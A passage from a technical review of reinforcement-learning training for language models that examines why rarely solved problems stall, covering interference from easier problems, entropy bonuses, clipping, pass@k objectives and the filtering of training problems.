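This count explains why larger groups did worse with the same number of attempts. With the most common switch, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, three of ten with groups of 64, and one of ten with groups of 256. The models found the winning switch about as often at each group size, but with larger groups the wins fell into fewer groups. A second win in the same group adds little, because the group's update already favours the switch. Groups of 256 also limited each run to 400 problems. About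 20 of those would have had a changed rule, so a run could hardly produce more than 20 successful groups. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all ten runs succeeded.

The formula for the average update does not predict this result, because without division it gives nearly the same average for any group size. How successes are spread over a run must therefore matter as well as their number.

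More training made up for rarity. On the standard budget, no run had learned the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, but with four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. For a switch ten times rarer still, the count implies that a run would need about 40 times the standard budget to have an even chance of learning it. One long run was a better use of attempts than several short ones. Nine of ten long runs succeeded, but when the researchers split each budget into eight fresh starts, only three of the ten budgets produced even one success.

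The threshold of 35 depends on the training recipe. In 910 runs covering the original recipe and 12 variations, the number of successful groups always predicted the outcome better than the number of winning attempts or distinct problems. But runs with lower learning rates, or with plain gradient descent instead of the usual optimizer, needed two to three times as many successful groups. Runs that divided by the standard deviation needed about one and a half times as many, even though division speeds up learning from rare successes in the one-parameter model. This is possibly because division also enlarges updates from groups in which all but one attempt succeeded, and in this world most of those successes come from using the key.

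Suppose a large language model also needed 35 successful groups. With a pass rate of 0.1% and groups of eight, one problem would need about 4,400 visits, or 35,000 rollouts, if its pass rate stayed the same. At 13 visits per problem, as in the Dafny run described earlier, reaching that total would take about 340 problems that all depended on the same missing skill.

This is only an illustration. The figure of 35 comes from models with at most 85 million parameters in one artificial world. The researchers hoped to repeat the test on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, but the model did not play whole games reliably enough.

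### Four programming problems

If rare success were the whole explanation, problems with similar starting pass rates should improve at similar speeds. A small experiment in *DRIVE* allows a rough check. Zhu and colleagues picked four of their 175 programming problems at random and trained on those alone for 60 steps, with eight rollouts per problem. The middle column below uses the formula for mixed groups:

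| Starting pass rate | Chance that a group of eight is mixed | Pass rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 86% | about 80% |
| 15.6% | 74% | about 80% |
| 12.5% | 66% | 12.5% |
| 12% | 64% | 36.7% |

The problem that started at 12.5% did not improve, even though two out of three of its groups should have been mixed, or about 39 over the run at one group per step. A flat gradient does not explain the result either, because in the one-parameter model a problem starting at 12.5% reaches about 75% by the time one starting at 15.6% reaches 80%.

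Four problems in one run are not much evidence, and estimates from a few rollouts are noisy. But the measured pass rate on this problem stayed around 12.5% throughout, which would be unlikely if the true rate were near zero. Something besides a shortage of mixed groups probably kept the model from improving on it.

One candidate explanation is the difference between correct and incorrect rollouts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that a GRPO update is the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the difference between the average gradients of the correct and incorrect rollouts. The standard deviation depends only on how many rollouts succeeded. The one-parameter model fixes the difference in gradients at 1 for every problem. In a real model it varies, and it may be small if successes have little in common that failures lack.

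Suppose a programming problem depends on choosing the right algorithm, and the model chooses it 12.5% of the time. Another problem requires 100 small details to be right, and the model gets each one right 97.9% of the time, independently, so its pass rate is also 12.5%. If each detail has its own parameter, exact gradient ascent initially raises the pass rate on this problem about 18 times more slowly than on the algorithm problem. If all 100 details depend on a single shared parameter, the pass rate initially rises about 5.5 times faster than on the algorithm problem. The two problems give mixed groups equally often, yet the model can learn them at very different speeds. Differences like these could also be part of why the starting pass rate was so little help to Duan in predicting which problems would improve.

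The updates are also noisy. Because all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, a success also reinforces wording and detours that didn't contribute to it. If the model fails because of scattered small mistakes, it may take many mixed groups for the useful part of the update to outweigh the noise.

Length limits could also have contributed to the failures. Zhu and colleagues note that harder problems tend to need longer responses and that their fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself in a loop until its output was cut off. If many failures happened this way, the model may mainly have needed to learn to finish its responses, and it would have learned little about the algorithm from the contrast between right and wrong programs.

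The other three problems could also have interfered, since all four share the model's parameters, but they seem to have helped with the problem that started at 12%. When Zhu and colleagues trained the model on that problem alone, it improved on it more slowly than when it trained on all four.

Alternatively, 60 steps may have been too few. In the puzzle world, 39 successful groups would give only slightly better than even odds of learning, and a run that stopped before the model learned the skill would look like a failure. Zhu and colleagues found in their single-problem experiments that more rollouts per step sped up learning. For a problem the model solves 12% of the time, going from 8 to 64 rollouts makes almost every group mixed, but this increases the number of mixed groups only about 1.6 times. Any further speed-up would have to come from something else, such as a less noisy comparison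 between correct and incorrect rollouts.

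## How training on easier problems affects the hard ones

Training on each problem updates the same model parameters, so an update that raises the pass rate on one problem also changes the pass rates on others. Sometimes it raises them too, because the problems need the same skill. Interference occurs when training on some problems makes the model learn another more slowly or lose the ability to solve it. Progress on a hard problem might therefore stall in a mixed training set even though the model could learn the problem if trained on it alone.

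For small updates, whether one problem helps or harms another depends on the angle between their gradients. Let g_h be the gradient of the pass rate on a hard problem and g_e the gradient for an easy one. If training follows the sum of the two, the pass rate on the hard problem changes at the rate

‖g_h‖² + ρ‖g_h‖‖g_e‖

Here ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient and ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The first term is the progress on the hard problem from its own update, and it is never negative. The second term is the effect of training on the easy problem. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) uses ρ as its measure of interference. Training on one problem helps the other when ρ is positive and harms it when ρ is negative. Because a rarely solved problem has a very short gradient, the second term can easily outweigh the first.

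### Ray interference

Schaul and colleagues named ray interference after a plot of learning paths that looks like a ray fish. Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a different action correct in each situation. Each situation has its own parameter, and a third, shared parameter makes the first action more likely in both. Changing the shared parameter therefore helps in one situation and hurts in the other, and ρ is always −1/2.

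Call the success rates in the two situations p_h and p_e, for hard and easy. With unlimited rollouts,

dp_h/dt = 2p_h²(1 − p_h)² − p_h(1 − p_h)p_e(1 − p_e)

Suppose p_h starts at 1% and p_e at 30%. The first term is about 0.0002 and the second about 0.0021, so p_h falls. p_e rises quickly, and its effect on the shared parameter fades only when p_e has almost no room left to rise. By then p_e is above 99.9% and p_h has dropped to about 0.03%. p_h then starts to recover, but very slowly, because its own gradient has also shrunk. It takes more than 60 times as long to reach 50% as it would have if trained alone.

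None of this depends on groups in which every rollout fails, since the equations assume unlimited rollouts. With groups of eight and a pass rate of 0.03%, only about one visit in 400 would produce a group with both right and wrong answers, which would also make the recovery more erratic.

The long plateau appears only when the situations pull shared parameters in opposite directions and the learner gets its training data from its own attempts, so that poor performance slows learning. Schaul and colleagues removed each condition in turn, and the plateau disappeared both times. They removed the first by giving each of the two situations its own parameters, and the second by using supervised learning, where the gradients conflict just as much but the learner sees the right answer however rarely it would have chosen it. With eight conflicting situations, the learner typically picked up a few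 together and then the rest one at a time, with each plateau much longer than the last.

### Mixing easy problems into a hard training set

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested whether training on easy problems hinders a model from learning to solve hard ones. They collected 256 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. They then trained the model on these problems alone, or together with easy problems that it solved about 30% of the time. The table gives success rates in percent. The hard set is the 256 hard problems used in training, while AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 are held-out competitions.

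| Training problems | Hard set, one attempt | Hard set, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.57 | 7.42 | 48.13 | 29.06 |
| 256 hard | 13.55 | 32.89 | 49.58 | 31.04 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.22 | 23.81 | 57.19 | 37.19 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.24 | 25.12 | 61.88 | 37.03 |

Plain reinforcement learning on the hard problems worked, raising the pass rate more than twentyfold. These problems were chosen because the model had never solved them, but its starting pass rate was 0.57%, not zero. At that rate, about one in 22 groups of eight attempts contains a success, which was evidently enough for learning to start.

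Even with no easy problems in the mixture, though, the model learned only a minority of the hard problems well and left most of them unsolved. It solved a third of them within 16 attempts. If every hard problem had reached a pass rate of 13.55%, it would have solved about 90%.

Adding easy problems to the training set lowered the pass rate on the hard problems, and adding more lowered it further. But the model could solve about as many hard problems within 16 attempts when trained with 1,000 easy problems as with 256. With 1,000, it solved many of the hard problems occasionally but very few reliably. The easy problems also improved competition results considerably, so a developer who cares about held-out mathematics might well accept the lower pass rate on the hard set.

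### Interference or fewer visits

Qu and colleagues attribute the loss to ray interference, but a simpler possibility is that the model practised the hard problems less. Their paper lists the same settings for its runs, 1,000 steps with a batch size of 32, and describes no adjustment for the size of the mixture. If the training program drew problems evenly, each hard problem came up half as often in the mixture with 256 easy problems as it did in training on the hard problems alone, and about a fifth as often in the mixture with 1,000.

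Fewer visits to the hard problems could explain the whole loss. In the one-parameter model, a problem that rises from 0.57% to 13.55% over a full run would reach only 1.1% with half the visits and 0.7% with a fifth of them, because progress is slowest at the beginning. The language model actually reached 8.22% and 2.24%, so the easy problems may even have helped, though the comparison is rough because the 256 problems must have had different pass rates.

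The learning curves are better evidence of interference. Qu and colleagues also tracked how many hard problems the model could solve within 32 attempts. When the training mixture included easy problems, this number at first rose faster than in the run on hard problems alone, even though hard problems made up a smaller share of the training. It then levelled off at a lower value, while the run on hard problems alone kept improving. If the only cause were training less often on the hard problems, progress would have been slower throughout. A cleaner test would give every hard problem the same number of rollouts in both runs and add easy problems to one of them.

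After training on easier problems, with pass rates around 60%, the model solved even fewer hard problems. Giving it hints on the hard problems during training prevented most of that drop.

In a similar experiment, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found that adding easier problems hurt performance on hard ones much less. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 problems. When all of them were hard, meaning no success in 128 attempts, the model got much worse at easy problems. Replacing half of them with problems it solved 30% to 60% of the time largely prevented this and only slightly reduced performance on hard problems.

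Cheng and colleagues tested on held-out problems, where the model needs skills that carry over to new problems. But Qu and colleagues tested on the 256 hard problems they had trained on, where repeated practice on a particular problem matters more, so practicing each problem less often would also hurt results more.

### One easy problem and one hard one

Qu and colleagues also trained on two problems at a time, one hard and one easy. They compared the text of the problems using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and picked either the easy problem most similar to the hard one or the easy problem least similar to it. They matched these two easy problems for difficulty.

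When trained on the hard problem alone, the model often earned no reward until it happened to solve the problem once, after which it learned quickly. When the unrelated easy problem was included, the model mastered the easy one early and took much longer to learn the hard one, as ray interference predicts.

The effect of the related problem is less clear, because the paper's two descriptions of it conflict. According to the main text, the related problem slightly speeds up learning on the hard one, but according to a figure caption, training on the pair takes many more steps than training on the hard problem alone. The only finding common to both is that a related easy problem is better than an unrelated one.

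If the pass rate is constant and low, the standard deviation of the wait for a first success is about as large as the average wait. By chance, one run can easily take twice as long as another with the same settings, so an experiment like this would need many repetitions to detect anything but a large effect.

### Solutions that become less likely

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) looked for interference in ordinary training runs. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before training, each model wrote four solutions to each problem. During training, they measured how each update changed the probability the model gave to the correct solutions, including those for problems outside the current batch.

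For a small step, a rollout with advantage A changes the log-probability of another solution by roughly

learning rate × A × (dot product of the two log-probability gradients)

If the dot product is negative, reinforcing a correct rollout on one problem makes the correct solution to another less likely. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average effect on correct solutions became more negative as training went on. Single-attempt accuracy kept rising, but after about 300 steps the model solved fewer test problems with 256 attempts at each than it had before training.

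After training, single-attempt accuracy rose for all three models on all four test sets, but success with the largest number of attempts fell in ten of the twelve comparisons. On Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning, the 7B model went from 11.6% to 29.4% with one attempt and from 66.9% to 60.7% with 256. Performance tended to fall on problems whose correct solutions the starting model was unlikely to produce.

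However, a solution can become less likely even as the pass rate rises. Suppose a model solves a problem in two ways, each 30% of the time, and after training it uses one 95% of the time and the other 1%. Its pass rate rises from 60% to 96%, but the average log-probability of the two solutions falls. Nguyen and colleagues found that when the number of solvable problems fell more between checkpoints, solutions also lost more probability. That supports their explanation, but a general narrowing of the model's answers could cause both declines.

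Their clearest example is the Qwen2.5-Math models, which sometimes solve a problem by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems at the start, and the models gradually stopped using code, even though code had been more accurate on Minerva. Training thus spread a habit that worked on most problems to problems where it worked less well, much as the key replaced the hammer in the puzzle world described earlier.

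Clipping, GRPO's usual safeguard, did little to prevent such changes because it limits how much token probabilities can change in the current batch, but not elsewhere. The share of tokens outside the clipping range stayed steady in the training batches but kept growing in the solutions that Nguyen and colleagues had saved.

### Problems lost during training

*Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an earlier manuscript on the method in *POPE*, describes a training run in which the share of problems the model failed in all 16 attempts first fell and then rose. After step 150, the model could no longer solve some problems that it had solved before training. Over the same period, the number of problems it solved on every attempt kept rising.

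A lack of successful rollouts can't fully explain such losses. Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on problems that it initially solved 30% to 60% of the time. At those rates, almost every group of eight rollouts includes both successes and failures, yet some of the problems still ended with pass rates close to zero. When they used 128 rollouts per problem instead of eight, keeping the total number of rollouts the same, the results were more even across problems. They attribute this to less interference.

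Other evidence of forgetting is harder to interpret because a model can solve a problem at one checkpoint and fail it at a later one by chance. *RLoop* (2025) compares pairs of checkpoints from the same run. The problems that the earlier checkpoint solved and the later one did not often made up more than 10% of the whole validation set, and sometimes as much as 35%. But if a model has a constant 50% chance of solving a problem and tries it once at each checkpoint, it will solve it at the first and fail at the second a quarter of the time.

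### When other problems help

Training on one problem can also help with another. In *DRIVE*, the model improved faster on one of the four programming problems when it trained on all four than when it trained on that one alone. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that even different programming problems share structure. They also report that learning one hard problem could improve performance on other hard ones, although training on a single problem usually had a negligible effect on the rest.

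Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in *ReSI-Math*. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on three problems from a pool of 28, one after another. Over 16 attempts at each problem in the pool, the number of correct answers rose from 37 to 128 out of 448. The three training problems could account for at most 48 of the 91 additional correct answers, even if the model went from never solving them to solving them every time, so at least 43 came from problems it had not trained on. The number of problems it failed in every attempt fell from 18 to 12.

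An average score can hide the fact that a training run helped on some problems and hurt on others. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a model trained only on mathematics with one trained on several subjects, using 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. The model trained on several subjects did better on 16 problems and worse on 11, with three ties. A split this close to even could easily be chance, but some of the differences on individual problems were large.

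### Relatedness, pass rates and shares of the batch

The sign of ρ, the cosine between two problems' gradients, depends on how the problems are related, and the size of its effect depends on the gap in their pass rates. Suppose the gradients differ in length only because of the pass rates, as in the one-parameter model. At pass rates of 1% and 30%, the hard problem's gradient is about a twentieth as long as the easy one's. If ρ is −0.05, updates on the easy problem cancel all the progress the hard problem makes from its own updates, and if ρ is +0.05, they double it. With four such easy problems in the batch for every hard one, a ρ of about ±0.01 has the same effect. Adding easy problems therefore magnifies both help and harm, and it also leaves fewer visits for the hard ones.

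Interference is difficult to rule out by measuring gradients. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports that the cosine between the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero throughout training, yet performance on mathematics later dropped. The gradients consistently conflicted in some parts of the network and consistently aligned in others, so averaging over the whole model concealed both patterns.

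Similar wording or subject matter is only a rough guide to whether training on one problem will help a model solve another. The four programming problems in *DRIVE* were chosen at random, and the model did better on at least one of them because it also trained on the others. In the Minerva example, training on mathematics problems interfered with other quantitative problems because the mathematics problems favoured a different method.

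Cheng and colleagues found that adding problems with pass rates of 60% to 90% brought no benefit and could reduce performance on both easy and hard problems. By the reasoning above, problems the model almost always solves should do little harm, because their gradients are also small. Dividing by the standard deviation, as Cheng and colleagues did, may partly explain the harm they found, because it gives nearly solved problems extra weight, which keeps them affecting the shared parameters for longer.

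## Adding randomness and changing the objective

Training can narrow the range of solutions a model tries. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, for example, the Qwen2.5-Math models gradually stopped writing code. If a model drops the approach that a hard problem needs, it becomes even less likely to solve that problem. Several remedies keep the same training problems but either make the model's attempts more varied or change how training scores them. Such a remedy may preserve solutions the model already finds sometimes without producing a first success on a problem it never solves.

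### Entropy bonuses

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ π(token) log π(token)

The sum runs over every token that could come next. Entropy is about 0.69 when two tokens each have a 50% chance, and about 0.06 when one has a 99% chance and the other 1%. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy usually falls during RLVR. In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that after GRPO training, a small Qwen model was almost fully confident in both its wrong and its right solutions.

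A long-standing remedy is to add a bonus to the objective:

objective = expected reward + β × average entropy

Here β is a small positive number. Some versions are more selective. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy term to each token's advantage. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature for each problem based on the model's past results on it.

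A plain bonus rewards all uncertainty, whether or not it is useful. If the extra randomness added a 0.1% chance at each step of a token that ruins the solution, only about 0.7% of 5,000-token solutions would contain no such token. Reasoning models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but long solutions can tolerate only a low rate of random ones.

Qu and colleagues tried an entropy bonus combined with a penalty for drifting from a reference model on the hard problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Throughout training, the model solved about as many of them within eight attempts as it did with plain reinforcement learning. Its entropy exploded early in the run and never came back down. The lack of successes probably contributed, because most groups contain no correct rollout at first, and in those groups the reward doesn't counteract the bonus.

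The bonus is hard to tune on easier problems too. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried three values of β. The largest, 0.005, could make the model collapse, and the smaller values could also lower its performance as training went on.

### A higher clipping limit

Under GRPO's clipping rule, each token contributes

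min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A)

where A is the advantage and r is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the rollout. In a successful rollout, a token stops contributing once r passes 1 + ε_high.

This limit mainly affects unlikely tokens. With ε_high = 0.2, a token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit, but a token at 1% reaches it at 1.2%. As Zhou and colleagues point out, clipping therefore limits how much the model can learn from a rare success. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises only the upper limit so that the model can learn more from these successes.

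Increasing the step size modestly helps only a little. Raising a token's probability from 1% to 50% takes about 22 rounds of updates with relative increases of 20%, and about 16 with increases of 28%. In every round, the model still has to produce a successful rollout containing the token.

On Qu and colleagues' hard set, a higher limit also raised entropy and didn't make more problems solvable than plain training did. They suggest that one or a few gradient steps can't make a whole unlikely solution likely, but can greatly raise the probability of some of its tokens. These are often words such as "Wait" or "maybe", after which the model is unsure how to continue. The update also takes probability away from tokens the model used to favour, so its choices become more random overall.

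In describing these tests, Qu and colleagues say that roughly 6% of the hard problems eventually yielded any reward with long training. That is hard to reconcile with their final results, in which the model solved a third of the hard set within 16 attempts after plain reinforcement learning. The final evaluation allowed twice as many attempts and twice as many tokens as the measurements during training, which may explain part of the gap. On either measure, plain reinforcement learning made some progress, and the tests of entropy bonuses and clipping showed no improvement over it.

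### Training on pass@k

Ordinary training maximizes the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k training maximizes the chance that at least one of k attempts does, so a model gains by trying different approaches when it is unsure. Differentiating the formula for pass@k gives

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p

With k = 8, the multiplier on the ordinary gradient is about 7.5 at a pass rate of 1%, 3.8 at 10% and 0.06 at 50%. Training therefore gives almost no weight to problems that the model solves half the time, which should also reduce interference from them. In the one-parameter model with unlimited rollouts, the pass rate grows only about five times faster at 50% than at 1%, compared with 640 times faster under the ordinary gradient.

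When p is close to zero, however, pass@k is approximately kp. Optimizing it therefore multiplies the gradient of every hard problem by about k, much as a higher learning rate would. This doesn't make a success more likely to appear in the group, and if none appears, the gradient is still zero.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derive a way to estimate this gradient from n rollouts of which c are correct. For a right-or-wrong reward, the version they use gives wrong rollouts no credit and each correct one

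C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n, k)

Each successful rollout earns the share of all possible selections of k rollouts in which it is the only success. With 16 rollouts and k = 8, a lone success earns 0.5. If four rollouts succeed, each earns 0.06, and if eight succeed, each earns 0.0006.

When Qu and colleagues tried pass@k training on their hard set, larger values of k lowered the average reward and the number of problems the model could solve. Their two reasons are that the objective can't produce a correct rollout when the model samples none, and that it gives wrong rollouts some of the credit for a correct one, which shrinks the difference in credit that the model learns from.

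The second reason depends on the implementation. Qu and colleagues used a simpler estimator from the same paper, which gives a correct rollout a weight of k/n and a wrong one k/n times the estimated pass@(k − 1) of the other rollouts, and they treated these weights as rewards. In a group of eight with one success, k = 4 gives the correct rollout 0.5 and each wrong one 0.21. With k = 8, all eight rollouts get a weight of 1, so subtracting the group mean leaves every advantage at zero. Qu and colleagues mention k = 8 as an example, and their main runs used eight rollouts per problem. If those runs also used k = 8, the objective would have erased the signal from rare successes. Walder and Karkhanis warn that subtracting an average from these weights biases the update.

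Another possible cause is slower learning. Chen and colleagues divide by a standard deviation, as GRPO does. When only one of 32 rollouts succeeds and k = 8, their formula gives that rollout an advantage of 1.7, compared with 5.6 under GRPO. They found that a larger k slowed training on mazes, but that a higher learning rate made up for it.

### Where pass@k training worked

Chen and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles in seven categories. The table gives success rates in percent for one attempt, for all the puzzles and for the category called Crypto, on which the smaller model did worst:

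| Training | 7B, Crypto | 7B, all puzzles | 32B, Crypto | 32B, all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary | 1.2 | 12.9 | 95.8 | 45.2 |
| Pass@k | 14.0 | 17.9 | 93.8 | 44.5 |
| Pass@k, then ordinary | 96.9 | 30.8 | 95.9 | 46.8 |

For the 7B model, pass@k training beat ordinary training in all seven categories, whose average starting pass rates ranged from 0.1% to 28.1%. The Crypto result is the most striking because the model started at only 0.1%. Its pass@k was 0.7%, several times its single-attempt rate, so its few successes didn't all come from puzzles it solved reliably. With 32 rollouts per puzzle, about 3% of groups would have contained a success at first. Puzzles in the same category probably require similar skills, so a success on one could help with the rest.

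The model trained first on pass@k and then in the ordinary way had a second stage of training, which may explain some of its lead. Ordinary training alone took the 32B model from 1.5% to 95.8% on Crypto, and pass@k training added almost nothing. Starting near 1% therefore does not always lead to a stall like the smaller model's.

Walder and Karkhanis report an even larger effect on an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. They used 16 rollouts per task and trained until the model had gone 1,000 steps without solving a new one. "Ever solved" below is the percentage of training tasks that the model solved at least once during the run, and "held-out" is its single-attempt success rate on other tasks:

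| Objective | Gemma2-9B, ever solved | Gemma2-9B, held-out | Llama3.1-8B, ever solved | Llama3.1-8B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.0 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 3.3 |
| Entropy bonus | 24.7 | 4.0 | 28.0 | 8.0 |
| Pass@8 | 84.1 | 26.7 | 88.9 | 29.7 |
| Pass@16 | 22.0 | 6.0 | 36.0 | 8.0 |

The figures are averages over three runs, with standard errors of two to five points, far smaller than the differences between ordinary and pass@8 training. Pass@16 training did much worse than pass@8. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to a noisier estimate when k equals the number of rollouts.

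These results show that changing the objective can restart learning that has stalled at a low success rate, but not that it works on problems with no successes to learn from. Walder and Karkhanis give no starting pass rates for individual tasks, and even the ordinary runs solved some tasks. The model could have learned from those first and then applied the skill to others.

But Qu and colleagues' hard set also yielded occasional successes, so a complete lack of successes can't explain why the two findings differ. The studies differ in the estimator, the number of rollouts and how much the problems in each set have in common. Training with Walder and Karkhanis's estimator on the hard set, with the same number of rollouts as plain training, would help separate these explanations.

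On problems that a model solves more often, pass@k training mainly preserves variety. When Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B on MATH, using pass@8 instead of the ordinary objective raised success within 16 attempts from 42.6% to 48.4% but lowered single-attempt success from 22.2% to 20.7%. In another run, training on pass@8 for 1,500 steps and then switching to the ordinary objective kept an advantage for multiple attempts without lowering single-attempt success.

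### Giving successes less weight

GRPO's positive and negative advantages always cancel within a group. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, examine what happens when they don't. In their simplified model, each possible response b has a score, and a higher score makes it more likely. One update changes the score by

η(A_b − Cπ_b)

where η is the learning rate, π_b is the probability of the response and C is the sum of the group's advantages. For a response that the model didn't sample, A_b is zero. In GRPO, C is zero too, so unsampled responses get no direct push. If training shrinks the positive advantages, C becomes negative and the scores of unsampled responses rise.

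Yu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on MATH with eight rollouts per problem. Dividing the positive advantages by ten gave better pass@k than GRPO on MATH and two competition sets. With 256 attempts, the model trained this way roughly matched its level before training, while the GRPO model fell below that level on two of the three sets. Multiplying the positive advantages by ten made entropy collapse. Raising entropy alone to the same level did not reproduce the benefit of dividing by ten and led to repetitive output.

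Shrinking the positive advantages could also make training unstable, because confident wrong answers sometimes displaced correct ones. Yu and colleagues' full method, A-GRAE, therefore adjusts the balance during training. They report that it improved accuracy and pass@k on seven benchmarks.

This mainly preserves variety. When all eight rollouts fail, there is nothing to rescale. The push towards an unsampled response is also proportional to its current probability, so a correct solution that the model almost never writes gains very little.

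### Signals for groups with no success

Some methods are designed to get a training signal from groups of answers that are all wrong, without changing the problem. RL-ZVP (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) replaces the zero advantages with values based on each token's entropy. According to *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), LENS penalizes a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the model was in it.

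In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compare each token's probability with its probability under a reference model. In a group where every rollout failed, their method penalizes tokens that have become more probable and mildly rewards those that have become less probable. They found groups with identical rewards in 58.8% of steps in an ordinary GRPO run on MATH, but that figure includes groups where every rollout succeeded. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late, when the model was presumably solving more problems.

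There is little evidence that these methods help with hard problems. In a comparison in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, training with RL-ZVP raised average scores on text tasks from the base model's 25.2 to 29.0 at 0.8 billion parameters, and from 45.3 to 47.5 at two billion. Those gains include the effects of ordinary GRPO training and of a buffer that replays earlier problems. The scores are averages over whole benchmarks, so they don't show whether any problem with a starting pass rate near zero became solvable.

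The verifier scores every rollout in an all-wrong group 0, so unless training also rewards partly correct work, only the model's own probabilities can distinguish the rollouts. Those probabilities don't reliably show where a solution went wrong. *EP-GRPO* used a language model to check the individual steps in failed solutions to MATH problems, and it judged 51.5% of them correct. A penalty on confident tokens can easily discourage those correct steps too.

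Discouraging failures can still help if the model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose it follows one wrong approach 90% of the time and solves the problem 0.1% of the time. If training cuts the wrong approach to 50% and the other responses gain in proportion to their probabilities, the pass rate rises fivefold, to 0.5%. If the failures are instead spread over thousands of different mistakes, discouraging eight of them barely changes the pass rate.

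## Filtering problems and allocating attempts

A developer who changes the objective must still decide which problems the model trains on and how many rollouts each one gets. Developers often filter problems by pass rate to save compute, dropping those that rarely produce mixed groups, which include most of the hard ones. This conflicts with filtering to improve the model on hard problems, where developers keep the hard ones and drop the easy ones.

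### Dropping problems that produce no mixed groups

The simplest filter is a screen before training, such as the one in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025). The developers had each starting model attempt every mathematics problem 16 times and every programming problem eight times, then dropped the problems it solved in none or all of its attempts. For the 7B model, this removed 21.4% of the mathematics problems because the model never solved them and 32.4% because it always did, leaving less than half.

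DAPO filters problems during training, using a method called dynamic sampling. The training program generates a group of attempts at each problem, discards the groups that are all right or all wrong, and draws more problems until the batch contains only mixed groups. Discarding an all-wrong group loses nothing, because the model would have learned nothing from it. A hard problem can still enter the batch when it occasionally produces a mixed group, whereas a screen before training would remove it permanently. The drawback of dynamic sampling is that it spends compute generating groups it then discards.

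Other filters predict which problems will give mixed groups before generating any rollouts, or after only a few. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) lists several that favour pass rates near 50%. Such filters almost never pick a hard problem. The usual argument for this target is that a right-or-wrong reward has variance p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, and this variance is largest at p = 0.5. The average size of GRPO's advantages also peaks there, as described earlier. But a large parameter update from one problem may do little to improve the model on others.

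### How much the filters discard

Qu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on DAPO-MATH-17K, a widely used mathematics training set, with 32 attempts of up to 16,000 tokens at each problem. The model solved fewer than half of the problems even once, so filtering out the unsolved ones would discard more than half of the set.

Many problems that a model fails at first become solvable later. In *Knapsack RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set with groups of eight rollouts. The share of all-wrong groups peaked near 95% early in training and fell to around 20% late in the run. Among problems that started with no correct rollouts, 53% had at least one at the end. Regression to the mean must account for some of those changes. Even so, a screen before training would have removed every problem that started with no correct rollouts, including the ones the model later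 learned.

Developers disagree about what to do with problems that the model never solves. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, write that practitioners routinely discard them. Koyluoglu describes several exceptions:

- The developers of POLARIS, a recipe for training reasoning models, screened out only the problems that the model solved in all eight attempts.
- MobileRL, a method for training agents that operate phones, lowers the weight of a task after two passes through the data without a reward and removes it after three more.
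- One project on search agents keeps such problems in training. In a run with Qwen3-1.7B, about 20% of its distinct queries changed from giving uniform groups to giving mixed ones.

Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, use reinforcement learning only on problems with pass rates between 5% and 70%. For problems below 5%, they fine-tune the model on additional worked solutions, some written by a stronger model, and then measure the pass rate again. They estimate that a problem with a pass rate of 0.1% could need 10,000 or more rollouts per step for a stable update. On 200 held-out problems, their method raised the accuracy of a model with half a billion parameters from 2.6% to 14.2%. GRPO reached 5.6% after fine-tuning on an equally large set with one solution per problem. The method requires worked solutions, which ordinary RLVR doesn't need.

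### Whether fewer wasted groups make a better model

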